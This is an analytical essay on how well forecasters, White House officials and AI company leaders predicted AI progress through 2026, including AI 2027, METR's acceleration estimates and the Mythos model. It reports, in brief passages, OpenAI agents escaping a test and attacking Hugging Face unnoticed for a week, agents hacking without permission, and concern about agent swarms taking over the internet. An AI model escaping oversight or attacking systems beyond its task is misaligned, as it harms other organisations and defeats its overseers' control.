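| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact partly because two errors cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

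Most of these forecasters came to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They had reason to expect fast progress and had to forecast only one year ahead, so their success does not show that the tournament's participants could have done as well in 2022. They roughly foresaw how capable the models would be, but underestimated how much money the companies would make and how dangerous the models would be. They put only a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did.

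*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. In the scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, a development predicted for two years after publication would take about three years.

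The results behind the average varied widely. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% in the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The length of programming tasks that AI could manage grew at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in the corrected version. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they chose to average over categories, which made the scenario look worse. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%.

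### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* gave 2027 as its authors' single most likely year, but they thought a later date was more probable than not. By late 2025 they had moved their dates later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, reported that they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus treated the change as vindication, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] ain't actually coming in 2027." A year later the authors thought AI might automate research in 2027 after all.

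| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's even-odds date | Lifland's even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human ones without AI | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
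| November 2026 | The same | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave their reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The length of task that new models could complete had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the task length AI would have to reach before it could replace programmers, from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about what the measured task lengths meant. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly.

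The November change was much larger. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the finding surprised METR too. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

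Three days after the project's update, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's report and progress in mathematics, where AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because researchers can quickly measure whether a new method improves a model. One critic replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel answered that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never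 seen.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI will speed up its own development so dramatically. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will build better AI many times in a row, without more chips or data from the outside world. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040. He thinks there is too little evidence that this feedback would last long, though he does not deny that AI is improving quickly.

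Other sceptics question the METR estimate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports their two main objections. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version, and its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models were improving, which could account for some of the gain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. This is good evidence against assuming that benchmark results carry over to ordinary work, but weaker evidence about the overall pace of AI research, which could speed up even if AI did only the short tasks.

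### How much the starting point matters

FrontierMath shows how one record can support very different forecasts. By the end of 2025 the best score had risen from 2% to 40.7%. Suppose a forecaster expects the same gain in 2026. Adding another 38.7 percentage points gives 79%, but doing it once more would give an impossible 118%. Forecasters can avoid this by working with odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed. A score of 2% is odds of about 0.02, and 40.7% is about 0.69, so the odds grew about 34-fold. Another 34-fold rise takes them to about 23, or a score of 96%. (Mathematicians call this adding the same gain in log-odds.)

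But the 2% was already out of date when 2025 began, because o3 had scored 24% in December 2024. Starting from 24%, the odds of a correct answer only slightly more than doubled during 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would give a score of 60%. The 24% is also open to dispute, because it came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026, adding percentage points | Forecast for end of 2026, multiplying odds |
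|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 18.7% | 63% | 67% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The score was 94% by September 2026, so the forecast that started from 2% was by far the closest. It was also the hardest to justify, because it counted o3's jump as part of 2025. A forecaster could have argued that such jumps happen regularly and that 2026 would probably bring another, but two scores could not show whether that was true. The choice of starting point changed the forecast by up to 36 percentage points, and the choice between points and odds changed it by up to 17.

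### Why forecasters expected slower progress

Todd thinks he gave too much weight to slow base rates, meaning the pace of change over a longer past. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new one continued. This hedge was reasonable, since assuming no change did well in the 2022 tournament. A general preference for slow change cannot explain both of the participants' errors, though, because they were too cautious about AI but too hopeful about green technologies such as hydrogen and carbon capture.

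Forecasts based on trends could also be too low. Many people in the AI Digest survey assumed that the companies' revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

Todd also says he read percentages too literally. On a steady exponential trend, he writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This mistake matters most when scores are low, and it probably lowered some forecasts of FrontierMath scores. But the table suggests it mattered less than the choice of starting point, and it cannot explain the researchers' date of 2054, because they were not extrapolating from a percentage.

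Forecasters may also have copied one another. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers about Millennium Prize problems, which would fit that explanation, but they could equally have been reading the same news. The experts disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half putting the chance of a solution by 2040 anywhere from 30% to 81%. In the 2022 tournament, participants tried to persuade one another, yet the experts' average forecast for the AI results stayed more than twice the superforecasters'.

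Shared influence is better documented in the November 2026 move to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project named the METR report as the biggest single reason for its change, and Patel cited it first among his evidence. He also thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with his essay. Their agreement therefore counts for less than it would if each had reached 2027 or 2030 from separate evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the earlier dates are broadly right but worries that some people have now gone too far. He also suspects that many should have changed their minds months before, when the companies were already describing the speed-up, a complaint that fits Jervis's point about evidence that arrives bit by bit.

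### Whether benchmark results prevent self-confirming beliefs

Companies test their models regardless of what forecasters believe, so an error in a forecast of next year's FrontierMath score soon becomes clear. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. The AI Futures Project adjusted its dates in response to evidence, moving them later when progress looked slow and earlier when it sped up. It also records its predictions before the results are known, and in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* it invited the public to do the same for a second year.

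Accurate short-term forecasts are weak evidence that someone's longer-term beliefs about AI are correct. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost unrelated to how people rated the risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

People can also accept a score but dispute its meaning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job. A sceptic could reasonably have said in 2024 that success in mathematics would not carry over to ordinary work. Dismissing a test only after AI has passed it is less convincing. Supporters of fast forecasts are also tempted to change their view of a test after seeing the result, when an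 AI scores highly but does not become a useful worker.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI can forecast as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best AI systems now predict events about as accurately as superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* responds to headlines of this kind by saying that the questions answered so far favour AI, because most are short-term and rich in data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but later questions can test its objection.

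AI forecasts may also change the outcomes they predict. Marcus complained that *AI 2027* worked as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could use the prospect of AGI to raise enormous sums. If it did bring them money, it helped make its own prediction come true. But the AI Futures Project also wants governments and companies to slow AI down, and its forecast for 2027 assumes that they don't, so the forecast would be wrong if they took its advice.

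For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If both happen, they will do little to show who is right, since Kokotajlo expects at least as much. Their disagreement about whether superintelligence will arrive before 2029 is easier to score. An observer might trust them equally at first, and take Kokotajlo's probability as 60% and Erdil's as 20%. If superintelligence arrives before 2029, the observer's confidence that Kokotajlo had the better forecast should rise from 50% to 75%. If it does not, that confidence should fall only to 33%, because Kokotajlo also allowed a 40% chance that it would not arrive.

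## The White House's view of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025, and two of President Trump's advisers took this as evidence against forecasts of very fast progress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, wrote on 9 August that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "now effectively proven wrong". Eight months later, a new model alarmed Vice President JD Vance, and the White House asked the model's developer to limit access to it.

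### What Sacks and Krishnan claimed

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints Sacks's post arguing against the forecast of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He wrote that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking each other. Models also still needed people to set their goals, prompt them heavily and check their work. He therefore thought predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

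Sacks also praised the strong improvement in AI models and admitted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He did not rule out AGI by any particular date. Krishnan's statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, had no such caveats.

| Sacks's claim, August 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading models have similar abilities | Mostly right. OpenAI had a model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos within about a month |
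| Companies keep overtaking each other | Right. Major releases from rival companies came days apart |
| Open models offer 80–90% of the capability | About right on one broad index (83%), but much too high for hacking |
| People must prompt models heavily and check their work | Much less true. AI agents can work for days without supervision |
| Predictions of mass job losses are overhyped | Right so far for total employment, but less so for young workers |

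Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead, which was good evidence against a monopoly, but he also treated it as evidence against rapid progress. Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* describes how OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Competitors can stay level however fast they are improving, and by METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress sped up while these companies were overtaking each other.

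His claim that models were "at zero" in setting their own goals is harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, people set the test's objective, but nobody told the agents to attack another company. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI took a week to notice the agents had escaped. People still chose the final goal, but they were not prompting the agents or checking their work.

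The evidence on jobs was already mixed when Sacks wrote. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) cited a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and other "technological updates". A year later, a Stanford study found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19% relative to less exposed ones, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That is a serious decline for one group, though it falls short of the "apocalyptic" job loss that Sacks was disputing.

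Krishnan's claim depends on what "imminent" means. Mowshowitz thought the claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not if it meant within several years. In September 2026 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Huang profits from enthusiasm about AI, and models still could not do many ordinary jobs, so his statement doesn't settle the matter. But one model could not disprove a forecast about the next several years.

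GPT-5 was also a poor model for the advisers to judge OpenAI's progress by, because it was designed to be cheap enough for a mass market. The month before its release, a different OpenAI model, not yet public, had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said at the time that GPT-5 was roughly in line with the existing trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looked small because OpenAI had released several major updates in between, compared with only one between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

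### Who shared the view, and how officials defended it

Many people in technology were saying similar things. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman was confident in January that the company knew how to build AGI, but by August was calling the term unhelpful. Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Sacks borrowed part of his argument from another investor, Balaji Srinivasan, and co-hosted a popular podcast with other investors.

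This agreement added little evidence, because most of these people were reacting to the same product launch. It may still have made the advisers more confident. A shared financial interest cannot explain all of the agreement, since Marcus had criticised AI companies for years and Sacks's investment firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House.

GPT-5 gave officials a new reason for policies they were already pursuing. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that before the model came out, Sacks had been describing AI as a race for market share and the administration had agreed to a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. Mowshowitz strongly opposed these policies, but the order of events supports him.

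In January 2025 Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order, including a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' safety tests, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Officials who doubted that AI was dangerous thus gave up a source of evidence that might have changed their minds, though the government could still test models itself.

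The officials argued in their defence that warnings of danger could do more harm than the danger itself. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to get rules that favoured it over its competitors. Anthropic's warnings could be correct even if they also served its interests. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the White House wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it thought 50 sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt". A government can reasonably want one national set of rules whether AI is improving quickly or slowly, so this part of the defence did not depend on GPT-5.

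### Mythos and the vice president

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned company heads about security a week before the announcement.

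In February 2025, Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In April 2026, after a White House briefing, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Anthropic's Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He said, "We all need to work together on this." *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of the White House's response.

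Vance had changed his mind about danger, and about one kind in particular. Nothing in his reported remarks concerned AGI or a take-off. His colleagues drew different conclusions from the same model:

| Official | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vance | Alarmed about attacks on local services |
| Bessent | Warned banks about Mythos, and feared that AI could help someone cause something "10 times worse than Covid" |
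| Kevin Hassett, economic adviser | Compared the expected oversight of AI models to drug approval |
| Sacks | Did not think Mythos was an "existential threat" if people used such tools to strengthen their defences |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Called Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "an ideological lunatic" |

The White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, this was apparently because officials feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. No law allowed them to block the release. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Some officials thought the response was an overreaction, and others were frustrated that Sean Cairncross,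 the national cyber director, controlled so much of it.

### What Britain had already published

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that the alarm had a basis. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for triggering security alerts. The result therefore supported Vance's worry about poorly protected local services more than fears for well-defended ones.

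The institute had made the trend public months earlier, on 18 December 2025, in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which was based on two years of tests. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 they completed half. The length of the hacking tasks they could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. The institute also thought it "plausible" that AGI would arrive in the coming years. Krishnan had said four months before the report that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved.

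The AI Security Institute warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but its trend lines can still be compared with what happened. By February 2026, the institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 at the eight-month rate and 5.9 at the 4.7-month rate. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

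Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute hacking tasks with 80% reliability. After about six months of growth, the task length would rise to 27 minutes at the eight-month doubling rate, or 39 minutes at the faster rate. Mythos completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its day, and six tasks are a small sample, but neither trend would have predicted anything close to this.

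Officials who followed the British figures would have underestimated AI progress, though they would have been right about its direction. The institute had an advantage over the White House advisers, who had named no result that would change their minds. It repeated the same tests, published a number that new results could contradict, and then acknowledged that the number was out of date.

Mythos had more effect on the White House than the trend report did, as Jervis would have expected of one striking case compared with a series of small ones. The report described gradual improvement in tests that few politicians would recognise. Mythos found flaws in widely used software, and its maker thought it too risky to release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* links Vance's growing concern to the briefing on Mythos.

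### The June order and the ban on foreign users

Trump signed an order on 2 June that created a voluntary system for checking the most capable models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency would run classified tests and decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant who said that Trump delayed signing the stricter draft after objections from industry and from Sacks.

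Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much more drastic step and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. It said the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and the risk no greater than with models already on sale.

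The ban is weaker evidence of a change of mind than Vance's call, because officials could have imposed it because they thought the models were dangerous, feared China or disliked Anthropic. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the White House gave another reason for its distrust, saying that Anthropic had let an organisation tied to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. People on the government's side also complained about how the company spoke to them.

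Some of the policy change also came from staff turnover, which can change a government's position without persuading the officials who held the old one. By mid-June, Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

### Trump's "hoax" and the task force

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that companies should slow down. Two days later Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He told a technology conference in Los Angeles by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over".

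Trump doubted that AI was dangerous, but not that it was powerful. He prefers to call the technology "super intelligence", and he told the conference that data centres were "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Huang, who took his call on stage, had called AI's risks overblown and declared eight days earlier that AGI had arrived. In August 2025, Sacks and Krishnan argued that AI was less capable than the alarmists expected. A year later, the White House and its allies mostly argued that very capable AI would be safe.

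Trump argued that regulation would make America lose its lead over China, though he conceded that "we have to be careful" and should "do things prudently". His allies described the warnings about AI as a campaign. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a "psyop" linked to the election season. Hallas (2026) adds in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks thought the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a worried Anthropic researcher, had been "orchestrated".

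Sacks and Trump described the AI industry's interest in regulation in ways that do not fit together well. Sacks had said in 2025 that Anthropic wanted regulation because the company would benefit. Trump later asked why any industry's leaders would call for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump was right about the effect of such rules, the company heads were speaking against their own interests, which makes their warnings more credible.

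It was fair to discount several warnings that came in one weekend and repeated each other. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened regardless of anyone's motives, and more than 1,290 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking for help to slow development. Someone who treats each new warning as proof of a conspiracy cannot learn from warnings. Amodei's forecast will have been wrong if agents are still nowhere near able to take over the internet in September 2027.

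Meanwhile, the administration prepared for some of the dangers Trump had dismissed. In September he and company heads agreed to a voluntary accord that uses outside auditors to check AI safety. His advisers' "Super Intelligence Force" then held its first meeting and chose to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the force also planned a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches.

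On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes mounting pressure on the administration over agents that hack without human permission. "Model control" is about keeping AI under human authority, so the advisers were studying a smaller version of the problem that the president called a hoax, although someone can take such attacks seriously and still think that a robot takeover is absurd.

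Better reporting could also help correct mistaken beliefs. AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers found them. An official who expects few attacks and receives few reports will think the expectation was right, even if victims are not reporting attacks. The administration had not made reporting mandatory, and Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* lists Vance among those who rejected tighter controls in September, five months after Mythos alarmed him.

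### Planning for the worst case

Nine days before Sacks's post, Chorev and Predd (2025) argued in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that leaders should prepare for an AI crisis this decade whether or not they expect rapid progress. They recall how the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the plans of three presidents. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take.

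Their list, like any list of surprises, leaves out the crises that never came. Preparation also takes money and attention. An article in Lawfare warns that if officials believe AGI is three years away, they can justify almost anything, including nationalising AI companies, restricting foreign researchers or banning large models. It argues that such measures could stifle the research and cooperation needed to make AI safe.

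Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on what it costs. Suppose a severe AI-assisted attack would do $100 billion of damage. A $1 billion programme of repairs and emergency plans that would cut the damage to $60 billion is worth paying for if the chance of the attack is above 2.5%. A ban that would cost the economy $50 billion and cut the damage to $40 billion is worth it only if the chance is above 83%. An official who thinks such an attack is unlikely can therefore support the repairs and emergency plans but oppose the ban.

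Most of the measures in the June order resemble the cheap programme. The order directed agencies to strengthen government computers, help rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools, and coordinate software repairs. The export-control directive was closer to the expensive ban. It was meant to reduce the danger, but it also cut off allied governments that were already using Mythos defensively, to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

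## AI companies' forecasts of their own progress

The heads of AI companies know about unreleased models and future spending, so they should be able to forecast AI progress better than White House officials. They also profit when investors and customers expect fast progress. Some of their boldest predictions were for 2025 and proved too early. In August 2026, however, Anthropic publicly described its progress as slower than its private figures suggested.

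### Predictions with deadlines

On 10 March 2025 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..."

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets Amodei's prediction that AIs would write 90% of code generously, counting only code at his own company. Seven months after the prediction, Amodei suggested that AIs were writing 90% of Anthropic's code, but Redwood believed they were not. If the prediction failed at Anthropic, it almost certainly failed for software elsewhere.

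Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic some months late. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool, Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's leaders later gave a slightly lower estimate of more than 90%, including scripts and experimental code. The Decoder reports that Claude's share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Amodei foresaw a very large change but expected it too soon. He could also influence the outcome, since a company can give its programmers an AI tool and encourage them to use it.

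Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". By the end of 2025, AI outdid most people at mathematics but could not do many ordinary jobs, so the prediction failed unless "smarter" means smarter in only some subjects.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has a better record of forecasting capabilities. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In October 2025 he announced the goals of building an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but warned that OpenAI might "totally fail". The September 2026 date has passed, but there is no agreed test of what counts as an intern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using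 AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | Missed, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Nearly true at Anthropic, not shown elsewhere |
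| Altman, June 2025: AI "likely" finds novel insights | End of 2026 | Correct |
| Altman, October 2025: automated research intern (goal) | September 2026 | No agreed test |
| Altman, October 2025: automated researcher (goal) | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Amodei told Patel that the technology had improved over the previous three years about as fast as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two is small in a ten-year forecast but longer than the entire period covered by a six-month forecast.

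These are only a few famous predictions, and journalists remember bold ones best, so we cannot judge from them how accurate company leaders usually are. Most also contained words such as "probably" and "may" instead of percentages, which makes it impossible to measure their calibration.

### What Altman thought he had got wrong

In August 2026 Altman said in a podcast interview that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Asianet Newsable called the remark "ominous" and took it to mean that AI companies had overestimated their industry's growth. Someone who read only Altman's remark might think he had lost confidence in the technology.

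He was talking about the economy. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected AI to disrupt software businesses very quickly, but people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He said the economy had "so much inertia" that it would adapt slowly "even with this incredible technology", and he was grateful because a slower change would be smoother. These remarks are consistent with his forecast of an automated researcher by 2028.

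Inertia was also a convenient explanation for OpenAI, whose revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's sales doubled. Slow adaptation may well have limited the whole industry, but it cannot explain why customers took up Anthropic's products so much faster than OpenAI's.

### How Anthropic understated its acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) By that point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

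In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the report's private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" the true figure exceeded two.

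METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

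This was METR's second criticism of the company's reasoning that year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Anthropic had a reason to play down the acceleration, because reaching the threshold would bring expensive duties, and a reason to play it up, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. No public evidence shows that either motive affected the wording. But unlike the American analysts who misdated the Soviet bomb, Anthropic had seen the evidence and acknowledged it in private.

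### How strong the evidence of acceleration is

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on an index that combines Anthropic's results on many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

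The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It may fall because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR acknowledged. For example, if an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if the 10 came from a slow period and the normal pace was 14, the ratio is only about 1.4.

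METR confidently ruled out one explanation for the steeper trend, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) more quickly. Anthropic had been adding compute for years, and the old trend already included that steady growth, so compute could explain the change only if it had started growing faster. METR did not find that it had.

METR was much less sure that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That supports the claim that AI was improving faster, but suggests the early part of the speed-up had a different cause. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

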